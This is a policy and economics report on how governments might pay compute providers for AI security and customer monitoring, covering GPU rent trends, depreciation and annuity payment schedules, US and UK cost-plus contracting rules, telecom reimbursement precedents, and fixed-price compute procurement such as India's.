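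By October, H100 rents were up 35% since January, and even the six-year-old A100 rented for more than at the start of the year, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Every chip the firm tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than a six-year straight-line decline would imply. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and has an interest in good news about chips, but the other indexes also show increases.

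A shortage of new chips explains much of this. According to Barchart's article, newer chips have three to four times the H100's capacity. By that estimate, a B200 at September's price of $6.75 supplied an H100's worth of computing for $1.69 to $2.25. Customers were still paying $3.28 for an H100, apparently because many could not get enough of the newer chips.

Rental prices showed signs of weakness by late November. Sen reports that SpaceX, which rents out computing power, cut its price for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had reportedly declined to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, below the index price of $6.53. The companies did not confirm the report. In the same week, B200 rents rose 4.7% and B300 rents fell 5.7%.

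RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* predicts that supply will catch up with demand around 2028, and that rents for older chips will then fall toward the cost of running them. That may be right, but Barchart's prediction of a glut also looked plausible in May, and rents rose instead.

The H100's rental price fell from $8 at the start of 2024 to $3.28 in September 2026, an average decline of about 28% a year. But it rose by more than 60% between January and September 2026. A payment scheme has to assume some rate of decline, and the price could instead rise over a contract of two or three years.

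### The example cluster

If equivalent compute gets 30% cheaper each year, the computing power of the example cluster ($100 million of accelerators with a five-year life and a 10% cost of capital) would cost $70 million new after one year and $49 million after two. The 30% is an assumption close to the average declines for the A100 and H100, not a forecast.

The buyer pays at the end of each year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the payments cover only the hardware, not running costs, and the cluster has no resale value after five years. In the formulas, K is the purchase price, r is the cost of capital, T is the cluster's life in years, and p is the yearly change in the price of equivalent new equipment.

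The first method, straight-line depreciation plus a return, repays an equal slice of the purchase price each year and adds a return on whatever remains unpaid:

Payment in year t = K/T + r × K × (1 − (t − 1)/T)

In year one, the provider receives $20 million for depreciation and a 10% return on $100 million, for a total of $30 million. In year two, $80 million remains, so the return is $8 million and the payment is $28 million. The payments keep falling, to $22 million in year five.

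A flat annuity, like many home mortgages, keeps the payment the same every year:

Yearly payment = K × r / (1 − 1/(1 + r)^T)

For the example cluster, this is $10 million divided by 0.379, which gives the break-even figure of $26.4 million. The return makes up $10 million of the first payment and $2.4 million of the last.

A tilted annuity also recovers the full investment, but each payment changes in line with the price of new equipment. If the first payment is A, the next is A(1 + p), then A(1 + p)², and so on. Discounting each payment and adding them up gives a present value of:

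A × (1 − ((1 + p)/(1 + r))^T) / (r − p)

Setting this equal to K gives the formula for the first payment:

First payment = K(r − p) / (1 − ((1 + p)/(1 + r))^T)

With p = −0.30, the numerator is $100 million × 0.40, or $40 million. The fraction is 0.70/1.10, or 0.636, and its fifth power is 0.104. The first payment is $40 million / 0.896, or $44.7 million, and each later payment is 30% smaller than the one before. When p = 0, the formula becomes Kr / (1 − 1/(1 + r)^T), which is the flat annuity.

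| End of year | Straight-line plus return ($ million) | Flat annuity ($ million) | Tilted annuity ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 26.4 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 26.4 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 26.4 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 26.4 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 10.7 |
| Total | 130 | 132 | 124 |
| Present value | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The totals differ because the provider has to earn a return for longer on money that arrives later. Each of the three schedules is worth exactly $100 million at the start, so a provider certain of receiving every payment would have no reason to prefer one.

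### Why the timing matters

The tilted annuity follows the price that providers would charge in a competitive market. A rival that enters after one year can buy the same computing power for $70 million. On its own tilted schedule, the rival needs to charge 70% of $44.7 million in its first year, or $31.3 million. The original provider charges the same amount in its second year, so neither can undercut the other without making a loss.

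The other schedules fall too slowly for that. In year five, a buyer on the flat annuity pays $26.4 million for computing power that a new entrant could supply for $10.7 million. The difference also shows in how much of the investment the provider has yet to recover:

| After year | Straight-line, still to recover ($ million) | Flat annuity, still to recover ($ million) | Tilted annuity, still to recover ($ million) | Price of equivalent new hardware ($ million) |
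|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 40.6 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 9.7 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 |

After three years on the flat annuity, the provider still needs $45.8 million for used equipment that the buyer could replace with new equipment for $34.3 million. A government facing a budget cut would be tempted to cancel, and the type of contract would determine who bears the loss.

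The tilted annuity also depends less on the hardware's useful life, which is disputed. If the example cluster lasts three years instead of six, the flat payment rises 75%, from $23.0 million to $40.2 million. The first tilted payment rises 26%, from $42.8 million to $53.9 million, because the schedule already recovers most of the cost in the early years.

Its weakness is that someone has to choose p in advance. The choice makes a large difference:

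| Assumed yearly change in price | First payment ($ million) | Fifth payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 61.2 | 3.8 |
| −30% | 44.7 | 10.7 |
| −10% | 31.6 | 20.7 |
| 0% | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| +10% | 22.0 | 32.2 |

(In the last row p equals r, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The first payment is then K(1 + r)/T.)

Suppose the cluster's market rent starts at $44.7 million and then rises by 35%, as H100 rents did between January and October 2026. Under the tilted schedule, the provider would receive $31.3 million in the second year for capacity it could rent to someone else for $60.3 million. It would already have received the largest payment, so it would have a strong reason to try to leave the contract. A fall in rents gives the buyer a similar reason to leave a flat schedule.

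Resale value and running costs would also change the numbers. If the provider could sell the cluster for $16 million after five years, the flat payment would drop to $23.8 million. That resale price is roughly the share of its original price that the A100 kept after almost six years. Electricity works in the other direction, because an old chip uses more power for the same output. Its owner therefore has to accept a lower rent, before power costs, than one would expect from the price of new hardware alone.

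### Buildings last longer than chips

The walls, land and power connection of a data center remain useful when the owner replaces the accelerators. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft extended the accounting life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25, starting in July 2026. The change moved some future leases out of the company's definition of capital spending, which cut its forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, although its investment plans stayed the same.

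A data center could need new cooling equipment long before it needs a new roof, because AI accelerators need far more electricity and cooling per rack than ordinary servers. SMM describes Chinese facilities moving from racks of 7 or 10 kilowatts to liquid-cooled racks of 20 kilowatts.

US data center leases have historically run for 10 to 15 years. A February article in Fortune (2026) reports that large cloud companies now want shorter initial terms with options to renew, because AI equipment typically has a useful life of only four to six years.

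Paying for chips and buildings on a single long schedule would leave the provider far short of recovering the chips' cost by the time they need replacing. If a government repaid the example cluster through a flat 15-year annuity, it would pay $13.1 million a year, and the provider would still have $81 million to recover when the chips reached the end of their five-year life. A $100 million building is much better suited to slow repayment. It would cost $11.0 million a year over 25 years, and the provider might replace the accelerators inside it four times in that period.

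## Cost-plus payment and the telecom precedent

A government that cannot predict what monitoring software, guards or chips will cost can use a cost-plus contract, which repays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee for profit. The US government has long bought weapons and research this way, and its rules show in detail how it might pay a compute provider.

Most of those rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers most federal purchases. The government recently rewrote it as the *FAR Overhaul*, and agencies can use the new text before formal rulemaking. Since April 2026, an executive order has made large cost-plus contracts harder to approve.

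### From the estimate to the audit

Suppose the Department of Commerce hires a provider to watch for customers nearing a compute threshold and classify their workloads. The two sides estimate that the work will cost $10 million and agree on a fee of $0.8 million.

The estimate is also a ceiling. The provider spends beyond it at its own risk unless the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, approves. Before signing, the government has to confirm that the provider's accounting system can separate this contract's costs from those of the rest of its business. The government also needs enough staff to supervise the work.

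The provider then bills for its costs as it incurs them. Under Part 31 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a cost is allowable only if it:

- is reasonable, meaning no more than a sensible business would pay under competition
- is allocable, meaning the contract benefits from it or has some other fair connection to it
- follows the applicable accounting standards
- fits the terms of the contract
- does not fall under a specific exclusion or limit.

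If an official challenges a cost, the provider has to prove that the cost is reasonable. Officials must take particular care when reviewing the costs of companies that face little competition, which could well include the largest cloud providers.

The exclusions cover bad debts, charitable donations and advertising that promotes the provider's services. A yearly cap also limits how much of any one employee's pay the provider can charge to the government. Agency heads can make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists, and a contract for AI security might need several.

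Shared costs are harder. A provider charges direct costs, such as an analyst who works only on this contract, straight to the government. It groups indirect costs into pools and divides each pool using some measure of who benefits:

Contract's share = shared cost × (contract's use / total use)

For example, a data center might spend $6 million a year on guards and cameras. If the government's work takes up 10% of the floor space, its share by area is $600,000. If the same work uses 5 of the site's 100 megawatts, its share by electricity is $300,000. The measure has to reflect the benefits each activity receives, and the provider cannot later remove items from it to improve the result. Even so, both measures sound reasonable, and choosing area over electricity doubles the government's bill for guards and cameras.

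The same method could let a provider charge the government for part of its existing usage-logging system, which it would have built anyway.

At the audit, the provider needs records showing that it incurred each cost and that the cost belongs to this contract. The contracting officer can refuse any claim that lacks adequate support. For some costs, the provider can screen a statistical sample instead of every transaction, as long as it reviews large or high-risk items separately. A provider that includes forbidden costs in its final claim for overheads may face a penalty.

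### Fixed, incentive and award fees

A fixed fee doesn't change with the provider's costs, although the two sides can adjust it if the work changes. In one version, the provider normally has to deliver a finished product to earn the whole fee, which would suit a working prototype of a classifier. In another, the provider supplies an agreed level of effort for an agreed period, which would suit a team of analysts.

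An incentive fee goes down when costs exceed a target and up when they fall below it:

Fee = target fee − supplier's share × (actual cost − target cost)

The contract also sets a minimum and a maximum fee. Suppose the monitoring work costs $14 million and the contracting officer approves the extra spending. With a fixed fee, the government pays $14.8 million. With an incentive fee that falls by 20% of the $4 million overrun, the provider loses its entire $0.8 million fee, and the government pays $14.0 million.

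The table gives the government's total bill at other costs, assuming a minimum fee of zero. The last column shows the bill if the fee were 8% of actual cost, which US law does not allow.

| Actual cost ($ million) | Fixed fee ($ million) | Incentive fee ($ million) | 8% of actual cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.80 | 9.20 | 8.64 |
| 10 | 10.80 | 10.80 | 10.80 |
| 14 | 14.80 | 14.00 | 15.12 |
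| 16 | 16.80 | 16.00 | 17.28 |

The incentive stops working once costs reach $14 million, because the provider has no fee left to lose. It also doesn't stop the provider from inflating the original target. A provider that expects to spend $10 million but persuades the government to accept a target of $12 million will earn an extra $0.4 million without saving any money.

A fixed fee doesn't directly reward overspending, but it gives the provider little reason to economize. The provider might put underused staff on the contract because the government would cover their salaries.

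With an award fee, officials rate the provider's performance at set intervals on cost, schedule and technical quality, and the government alone decides the amount. A provider whose overall performance is below satisfactory gets no award fee and cannot earn the lost money back in a later period. Award fees are meant for work that is too complex or uncertain for numerical targets, which fairly describes workload classification today. The agency has to show that the benefits justify the extra administration. Officials would also need some way to tell whether a monitoring team was vigilant or just had few incidents to handle.

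A government might prefer to reward results, for instance with a bonus for each dangerous customer the provider correctly identifies. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, such a contract would also need a cost incentive or some other limit on costs. Otherwise, the provider could spend $5 million of public money to earn a $50,000 bonus.

### Why the fee cannot follow actual costs

In the last column of the table, every extra dollar of cost earns the provider another eight cents of profit. A provider would have no financial reason to save money, and a dishonest one could raise its profit by wasting it. The US government used contracts of this kind during the First World War, and Congress later banned them.

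Whether the ban applies depends on how the payment works, whatever the contract calls it. US courts look for a percentage set in advance and applied to actual costs, so that the supplier's total payment is unknown at the start and rises with its spending. A fee of 8% of the *estimated* cost is legal because it becomes a fixed sum once both sides sign. In most cases, the main contractor also has to keep percentage-of-cost fees out of its subcontracts, so a cloud company could not get around the ban by hiring a security firm on those terms.

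The statute also limits fixed fees. CustomsMobile's *§ 3905. Cost contracts* generally caps the fee at 10% of the estimated cost for civilian agencies, while its *§ 3322. Cost contracts* allows up to 15% for defense research and development. *15.404-4*, a section of the FAR from before the rewrite, also uses the 10% limit for most contracts. The fee for the monitoring contract could therefore be no more than $1 million. Because the cap depends on the estimate, a provider still gains if it gets the estimate raised before signing.

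The UK has taken a different approach for defense contracts awarded without competition. Its Single Source Contract Regulations, which date from 2014, generally cover such contracts above £5 million. Costs have to be appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable, a test much like the American one. The price is then:

Price = allowable costs × (1 + contract profit rate)

The profit rate starts from a baseline that the government sets each year, recently a little over 8%, with adjustments for risk, incentives and the supplier's capital.

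Under the UK's cost-plus method, the profit rate applies to actual allowable costs. At a rate of 8%, if a supplier's costs rose from $10 million to $14 million, its profit would rise from $0.8 million to $1.12 million. US law forbids profit that grows with costs in this way, while the UK relies on officials to reject unreasonable costs. The UK also offers an estimate-based fee, which repays actual costs but calculates profit on the original estimate. This works like the American fixed fee and seems safer for monitoring, because an official would struggle to say how many hours an investigation should have taken.

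### Paying for chips

Cost-plus rules were not written for equipment that loses much of its value in three years. They allow companies to charge for depreciation. But on contracts outside the full federal Cost Accounting Standards, the charge cannot exceed the depreciation in the company's financial accounts, and it must be consistent with how the same part of the business depreciates its commercial equipment.

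A provider that depreciates servers over six years in its accounts would recover $16.7 million a year on the $100 million example cluster, even if the chips lost value much faster. To charge the government on a three-year schedule, it would generally have to use three years for similar commercial equipment too, which would lower its reported profits. Writing the chips down after their market value fell would not let it charge more, because Part 31 limits depreciation to what it would have been without the write-down. The provider could revise its estimate of the chips' useful life if it had good grounds to.

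The opposite problem arises once a chip is fully depreciated in the provider's accounts. The provider can no longer charge depreciation, but it can negotiate a reasonable fee for using the equipment. The two sides have to consider the original cost, the estimated useful life, any loss of efficiency and how much depreciation the government has already paid. Such a fee would suit the older accelerators that were still being rented out in 2026.

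Financing costs are a bigger problem. The government allows an imputed "cost of money" on the undepreciated investment, at a rate the Treasury sets, rather than repaying actual interest. Suppose this rate is 4.5% while the provider's investors require 10%. With straight-line depreciation over five years, the undepreciated balances at the start of each year add up to $300 million. The investors need a return of $30 million, and the cost of money provides $13.5 million. The other $16.5 million would have to come from the fee.

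A fixed fee may not be large enough to give investors the return they need. An Energy Department rule, *915.404-4000 Profit*, includes the cost of money in the estimate used to calculate the maximum fee. On that basis, the hardware's estimated cost is $113.5 million and a 10% fee is $11.35 million, about $5 million less than investors need. The 15% limit for defense research would allow $17.0 million, which is just enough. Adding electricity and staff to the contract would raise the maximum fee, but the provider would also expect some profit on that work.

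### If the contract ends after three years

After three years of straight-line depreciation over a five-year life, the provider still has $40 million of the example cluster's cost to recover. Who bears that $40 million depends on how the contract ends.

If the contract was for only three years, it expires, and the government owes nothing for the remaining life of the chips. The same is true if the government declines the next option on a one-year contract with yearly options to renew. Under such a contract, a provider might expect five years of work but have a legal right to only one.

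If the government cancels a five-year contract after three years for its own reasons, the provider can usually claim payment for work already done, a fee on that work and the reasonable cost of closing the contract down. The government does not pay the profit the provider would have earned in the remaining two years.

The long-standing rule on termination costs can also cover the lost value of special equipment, under these conditions:

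- The provider cannot reasonably use the equipment in its other work.
- The government protects its own interest, for instance by taking ownership.
- The claim is limited to the canceled part of the work for which the provider bought the equipment.

If the provider bought the cluster solely for this contract and the government canceled two of its five years, the limit would be 40% of $100 million, or $40 million, which equals the undepreciated amount. But ordinary accelerators would probably fail the first condition, because the provider could rent them to someone else. A tamper-proof module designed for one government inspector would be much more likely to meet it.

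If its claim fails, the provider keeps the chips, so it does not lose the full $40 million. In the example, equivalent new hardware costs $34.3 million by then. Used chips should sell for no more than that, so the provider would lose at least $5.7 million. If rents had risen as they did for most of 2026, the provider might be glad to keep the chips.

It is safest to settle this before the provider buys anything. Part 31 encourages advance agreements on unusual costs, such as idle capacity, but these agreements cannot allow a cost that the rules forbid. The contract could also set an early-cancellation payment that falls each year. Alternatively, the government could buy the accelerators and pay the provider to run them. This would leave the provider with no hardware to write off, but the government might not know how to sell the chips afterward.

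### Ordinary cloud services are probably excluded

Many of these questions may never arise, because Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* bars the US government from using any type of cost-reimbursement contract, including cost-plus, to buy commercial services. It also requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when these meet their needs. The Defense Acquisition University's guide, *Contracting Cone*, lists the main alternatives as fixed prices and, with authorization, payment for labor hours and materials.

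A service is generally commercial if companies sell it in a competitive market at established prices. Renting accelerators by the hour almost certainly qualifies, since providers publish their prices. A custom system for classifying workloads probably does not, because nobody sells one to the public. A high-security data center might or might not qualify, depending on how much it differs from what banks and other cautious customers already buy.

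Agencies also have some discretion to treat purchases that help defend against cyberattacks as commercial, even when they otherwise wouldn't be. A provider might welcome that, because commercial contracts involve much less accounting, but commercial treatment would rule out cost-plus payment. For contracts above $25 million awarded without competition, it also would not exempt the provider from the government's accounting and cost-disclosure requirements.

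A government could pay a fixed price for a project's compute and use cost-plus payment for developing verification software. The *FAR Overhaul* encourages agencies to look for parts of a contract that can have a fixed price. It also tells them to avoid extended use of cost-plus once experience gives them a better basis for setting prices. Monitoring might be cost-plus for the first two years and fixed-price after that.

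Approval is the other obstacle. Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, explain how agencies should apply the executive order that made fixed prices the default. For contracts without a fixed price, the agency head or a senior official with delegated authority must approve a written justification at or above these values:

| Agency | Threshold |
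|---|---|
| Department of Defense | $100 million |
| NASA | $35 million |
| Department of Homeland Security | $25 million |
| All other agencies | $10 million |

The example monitoring contract would need this approval at the Department of Commerce but not at the Department of Defense. Research and development contracts and contracts that support an emergency response are exempt. According to Rhodes and colleagues, the requirement also applies to existing contracts that had at least 18 months left in July 2026. An agency could therefore review a provider's cost-plus contract partway through its term.

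Congress can also create a separate reimbursement scheme with its own rules about which costs to repay. The US and the UK have both done this for telecom companies, which were in a position much like the one compute providers may face. Each government wanted the companies to add something to their networks that would benefit them little.

### Wiretaps and the equipment already in place

By the early 1990s, new telephone technology was making it harder for police to carry out court-approved wiretaps. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks and authorized $500 million to help pay for it.

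Under the law, the government could repay companies the reasonable cost of modifying equipment installed by January 1, 1995. If a company asked for the money and the government did not agree to pay, the law treated the equipment as compliant until the company replaced or significantly upgraded it. Companies generally had to pay to make newer equipment compliant themselves, unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that compliance was not reasonably achievable.

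This protected companies from an expensive duty they could not have planned for and gave them a reason to include the capability in their next purchase. But the industry did not publish a technical standard until late 1997. Equipment installed in the meantime was installed too late to qualify for automatic reimbursement, even though it had been designed before the standard existed. The FCC moved the main compliance date from October 1998 to June 2000.

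CALEA also treated shared costs more strictly than a normal cost-plus contract does. If a modification had other uses, a company could recover only the extra cost of making it suitable for wiretaps. Under the same rule, a compute provider could charge for storing its existing billing logs longer or converting them to a format that investigators need, but not for the logs themselves. The rule protects well against inflated claims, although someone still has to decide what the company would have built without the law.

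The FBI spent much of the money on software licenses from equipment manufacturers, which then made the software available to telephone companies. Negotiating with a handful of manufacturers was easier than checking claims from a huge number of carriers. A government that wanted a new monitoring feature in accelerators could similarly pay Nvidia and a few other chip designers instead of every data center.

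The FBI had spent most of the $500 million by the mid-2000s. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the program in 2004. At that time, the FBI estimated that companies had activated the software on only a small minority of their landline switches, so the government had paid for a capability that police often could not use. It might have done better to hold back part of the money until the wiretap function worked.

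A cut-off date like CALEA's would suit accelerators better than it suited telephone switches, which can stay in service for decades. If the government paid to modify existing chips and required all new chips to have the feature built in, most of the old ones would be gone within five or six years. The government's bill would shrink as providers replaced their hardware, provided the technical standard was ready before the cut-off date.

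### The UK's contribution to data retention

Heim and colleagues cite telecom data retention as a precedent for regulating through private companies. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can order telecom companies to keep records of their customers' communications, such as who contacted whom and when. It must make an "appropriate contribution" to their costs, which cannot be zero but need not cover the full amount. Ministers told Parliament that they would continue to cover reasonable costs in full, but that promise does not bind later governments.

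Official cost estimates depend heavily on what a government asks companies to keep. In 2012, the Home Office estimated that a broad communications data bill would cost £1.8 billion over ten years. A parliamentary committee found the figure unreliable, partly because the Home Office had not consulted the industry about it, and the bill never became law. For the 2016 act, the Home Office estimated that retaining internet connection records, which show the services a device has connected to, would cost about £174 million over ten years. The two estimates cover different duties, so they don't show that the same work became less expensive.

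The government may audit companies that claim reimbursement, but the companies generally cannot reveal that they have received a retention order, so the public has no good way to compare companies' claims. The UK scheme is therefore weak evidence on whether reimbursement leads to inflated claims. AI monitoring could have the same problem if a government kept its contracts secret to avoid helping attackers.

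A partial contribution gives companies a reason to control costs. If a government paid 80% of the $14 million monitoring bill, it would pay $11.2 million and the provider would pay $2.8 million. The *FAR Overhaul* describes a similar arrangement, the cost-sharing contract, in which the government repays an agreed portion of allowable costs and adds no fee. But the provider also saves 20 cents for every dollar of useful monitoring it leaves out. Partial payment is therefore safer for record keeping, where an inspector can check whether the records exist, than for investigating suspicious customers.

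### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

In 2020, Congress created a program, run by the FCC, to reimburse smaller telecom companies for removing equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that US officials consider a security risk. This is the telecom scheme most similar to paying for secure AI infrastructure, because companies had to replace working hardware for national security reasons.

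The expected cost roughly tripled in two years:

| Date | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Early estimates from companies that appeared eligible | About $1.6 billion |
| December 2020 | Money from Congress | $1.9 billion |
| February 2022 | Companies' applications | About $5.6 billion |
| June 2022 | Costs the FCC accepted after review | $4.98 billion |

Some companies may have contributed to the increase by inflating their claims once public money was available, and the FCC found that many applications lacked adequate estimates or supporting documents. But Congress also widened the program after the first estimates, raising the size limit from 2 million customers to 10 million. The FCC's review cut the total by about 11%, and some of that reduction may have come from ineligible applications. Most of the increase remained after the review, which suggests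 that the early estimates were too low.

The FCC published a catalog of typical costs to help it judge claims. A similar catalog for secure data centers could list prices for encryption devices and shielded racks, but accelerator prices would be hard to keep current because they can change a great deal within a year.

The shortage of money did more damage. In July 2022, the FCC told companies with up to 2 million customers, which had priority, that it could cover only about 39.5% of their approved costs. Companies were supposed to finish within a year of their first payment. Many needed extensions, often because they could not afford the rest of the work, and equipment that Congress wanted removed for security reasons stayed in use.

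Congress fixed the shortfall in December 2024, almost two and a half years later, when it allowed the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion. The FCC would repay the loan from an auction of radio frequencies.

A delay like this could be expensive for a compute provider. Suppose a provider bought the example cluster for a government program, received $39.5 million at once and waited two and a half years for the other $60.5 million. At a 10% cost of capital, the wait would cost it about $16 million, and a scheme that repaid only the purchase price would cover none of it. The provider could instead delay the purchase and benefit from falling chip prices, but the government would have no secure cluster in the meantime. A fairer law would suspend the provider's duty until the money arrived, as CALEA did for old equipment, or require the government to pay interest on late reimbursements.

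The FCC also had to decide what counted as a fair replacement for old equipment. Some companies ran networks on technology that manufacturers had largely stopped selling, so they could not buy an exact match. The FCC let them replace older mobile equipment with 4G systems, including some that they could later upgrade to 5G. Companies had to pay for improvements beyond a comparable replacement. Even so, a company could give up equipment near the end of its life and receive equipment that would last many more years.

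With accelerators, this benefit could be large. If a new security rule forced a provider to scrap the example cluster after three years, new hardware with the same computing power would cost $34.3 million. The old cluster's last two years would be worth only $22.8 million on the tilted annuity, which follows the falling price of equivalent compute. A government that paid the full price of the replacement would leave the provider $11.5 million better off than before the rule. It could instead pay $22.8 million, less anything the provider earned by selling the old chips, plus the cost of installing the new ones earlier than planned.

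## Fixed prices

A fixed-price contract removes most of the accounting that a cost-plus contract needs, such as deciding whether to divide the cost of the guards according to floor space or electricity use. The two sides agree on a price in advance. The provider keeps the savings if the work costs less than expected and pays the extra if it costs more.

The hard part of a fixed-price contract comes before signing, when the buyer has to describe the work precisely and the provider has to guess its cost.

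### A whole service or an hour of computing

A fixed price can cover a defined service, such as a year of record keeping or an accredited secure facility. Suppose a government pays a provider $590,000 a year to monitor customers near a compute threshold, assuming 50 customers and 100 hours of work on each. If 80 customers approach the threshold, the work costs $944,000 and the provider loses $354,000. If only 30 do, the provider makes an extra $236,000. A price of $11,800 per customer would remove most of this risk and still reward the provider for working efficiently.

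A fixed price can also apply to each accelerator-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. This suits compute for safety research because cloud companies already sell it that way. The price depends heavily on how the customer buys. Sochat and Milroy (2025), in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models*, report that an Amazon server with eight H100s cost between $55.04 and $92.46 an hour on demand, but $31.46 if the customer reserved it in advance.

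What customers get for an hour of computing also varies. Customers who order the same type of machine can receive different processors, especially in large orders. Sochat and Milroy compare this to buying "white fish" at a supermarket. In one performance study, researchers were charged $4,000 while waiting for machines they never received. A government buying accelerator-hours would need to specify the chip, the network between chips and when billing starts.

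The two kinds of contract divide the risks differently:

| What happens | Fixed price for a service | Fixed price per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|
| The work costs more than expected | Provider pays | Provider pays |
| Equivalent compute gets cheaper | Buyer overpays until the contract ends | Buyer overpays if it has promised to buy a set number of hours; otherwise it can leave, and the provider loses |
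| The buyer's requirements change | Buyer has to negotiate a new price | Buyer can switch to another listed chip, but has to negotiate anything else |
| The buyer needs less than expected | Buyer still pays the full price | Provider loses the income, unless the contract has a minimum purchase |

### When the work changes

Fixed prices give a supplier a strong reason to control costs, but private companies sometimes choose cost-plus contracts instead. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) offers an explanation, using construction as its main example. Neither the builder nor the customer can foresee every problem, and under a fixed price, any work missing from the original plan needs a new deal. By then the customer can't easily switch to another builder, and the builder knows more than the customer about what the change will cost. They haggle, and sometimes fail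 to agree on a change that would have been worth making. Under cost-plus, the builder does the extra work and bills the customer for it.

A simplified version of their argument is that a fixed price is better when:

S > q × H

A fixed price is the better choice when S > qH, where S is the saving from tighter cost control, q is the chance of an important change and H is the cost of renegotiating it, including delays. Suppose a fixed price would save $1 million on a $10 million monitoring contract and a change would cost $3 million to renegotiate. The fixed price is then better if the chance of a change is below one in three. Changes are more likely in complex work because the plan leaves more out. Bajari and Tadelis therefore predict that buyers will use detailed plans and fixed prices for simple projects, and looser plans and cost-plus contracts for complex ones.

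Renegotiation seems to be expensive even for familiar work. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that the costs of adapting to changes in highway paving contracts came to 7.5–14% of the winning bid. For a $300 million secure facility, that would be about $23–42 million, although paving contracts are a poor guide to contracts for a building full of accelerators.

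The 2001 model assumes that the supplier has no private knowledge of its costs before signing, but a large cloud company almost certainly knows more about its costs than a government does. Competing bids can reveal some of that information if there are enough bidders.

On this argument, a fixed price suits customer checks, because the steps are fairly simple and a government can list them in advance. It suits workload classification poorly, because the software is unproven and customers will change how they train models. A secure facility falls in between. Its builder can price walls and shielding, but the SL5 standard is still a preliminary draft. If the final version required thicker shielding after the walls were up, the provider could ask for almost any price. It would be safer to pay for the design on a cost-plus basis and fix the construction price once the standard is settled.

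### Savings that lower quality

A provider can also save money by doing a worse job. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) analyze this in *The Proper Scope of Government*, where a contractor puts effort e into cutting costs. The effort saves c(e), but it lowers quality by b(e) in ways that the contract cannot specify. The contractor keeps the savings and ignores the damage, so it chooses e to maximize:

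c(e) − e

The best choice for society would maximize:

c(e) − b(e) − e

A contractor paid a fixed price keeps the savings from cutting costs, so it cuts too much whenever doing so harms quality. A public employee keeps little of the savings and has less reason to cut corners, but also less reason to find real efficiencies. Cost-plus payment similarly weakens the incentive to cut costs.

The paper's main example is private prisons. A government can write cell sizes and meals into a contract, but it struggles to specify how good the guards should be or exactly when they should use force. Prison companies save money largely on staff, which the contract specifies least well.

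Customer checks have a mild version of this problem. A provider that spent 70 hours instead of 100 on each of 50 customers would save $177,000 a year, and its files would still show 50 completed checks. Tracing a customer's real owners takes judgment, and a tired analyst can stop one company before reaching them.

The problem is worse for workload classification. Someone has to investigate every alarm, so a provider on a fixed price saves money by setting its software to raise fewer of them. The government would see few alarms and a low bill whether the customers were harmless or the software was missing harmful workloads.

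An inspector at a secure facility can measure the shielding and count the encryption devices, but cannot as easily measure how alert the guards are. If a post needs two people around the clock at $118 an hour each, replacing them with less experienced staff at $70 an hour would save the provider about $840,000 a year.

Reputation limits the damage that fixed prices can do to security. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny accept that competition can discipline a private supplier, and a provider that let thieves copy a developer's model weights would probably lose that developer and others. But if a provider overlooked a dangerous customer, nobody might ever find out. Fixed prices are therefore a bigger risk for monitoring than for security, even though monitoring costs far less.

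### How India set its hourly prices

The IndiaAI Mission, an Indian government program that subsidizes computing for startups, researchers and public bodies, uses fixed hourly prices. Its budget is ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion at early 2025 exchange rates). Little of this is safety work, but a government buying compute for safety researchers could use the same method.

In August 2024, the mission invited companies to join a list of approved suppliers. IndiaAI's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024) asked for separate technical and price proposals and set a contract length of 36 months. Nineteen companies applied. Officials judged ten technically qualified and opened price bids only from those ten, according to *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), published by India's ministry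 of electronics and information technology (MeitY).

The companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip they offered. The lowest bid for each type, called L1, became the price for everyone, and other bidders could supply that chip only if they matched it. Longer commitments were cheaper. For a single H100 in its SXM version, the lowest bids were:

| Commitment | Price per hour (₹) | Reduction from on-demand price |
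|---|---|---|
| On demand | 170 | – |
| One month | 149 | 12% |
| Six months | 139 | 18% |
| Twelve months | 130 | 24% |

Across all chips, the average was ₹115.85 an hour, or about $1.33. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) put this at 42% below market prices. That discount may be overstated, because almost any bid would look low against some of the market prices on the ministry's own list. The list prices an SXM H100 at ₹480 on its own but ₹11,208 for a set of eight, which is ₹1,401 each.

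Some of the first bids were very high. A set of eight PCIe H100s cost ₹9,966 an hour, almost five times as much per chip as a single one. Choosing the lowest bid does little to reduce prices when there are few other bidders.

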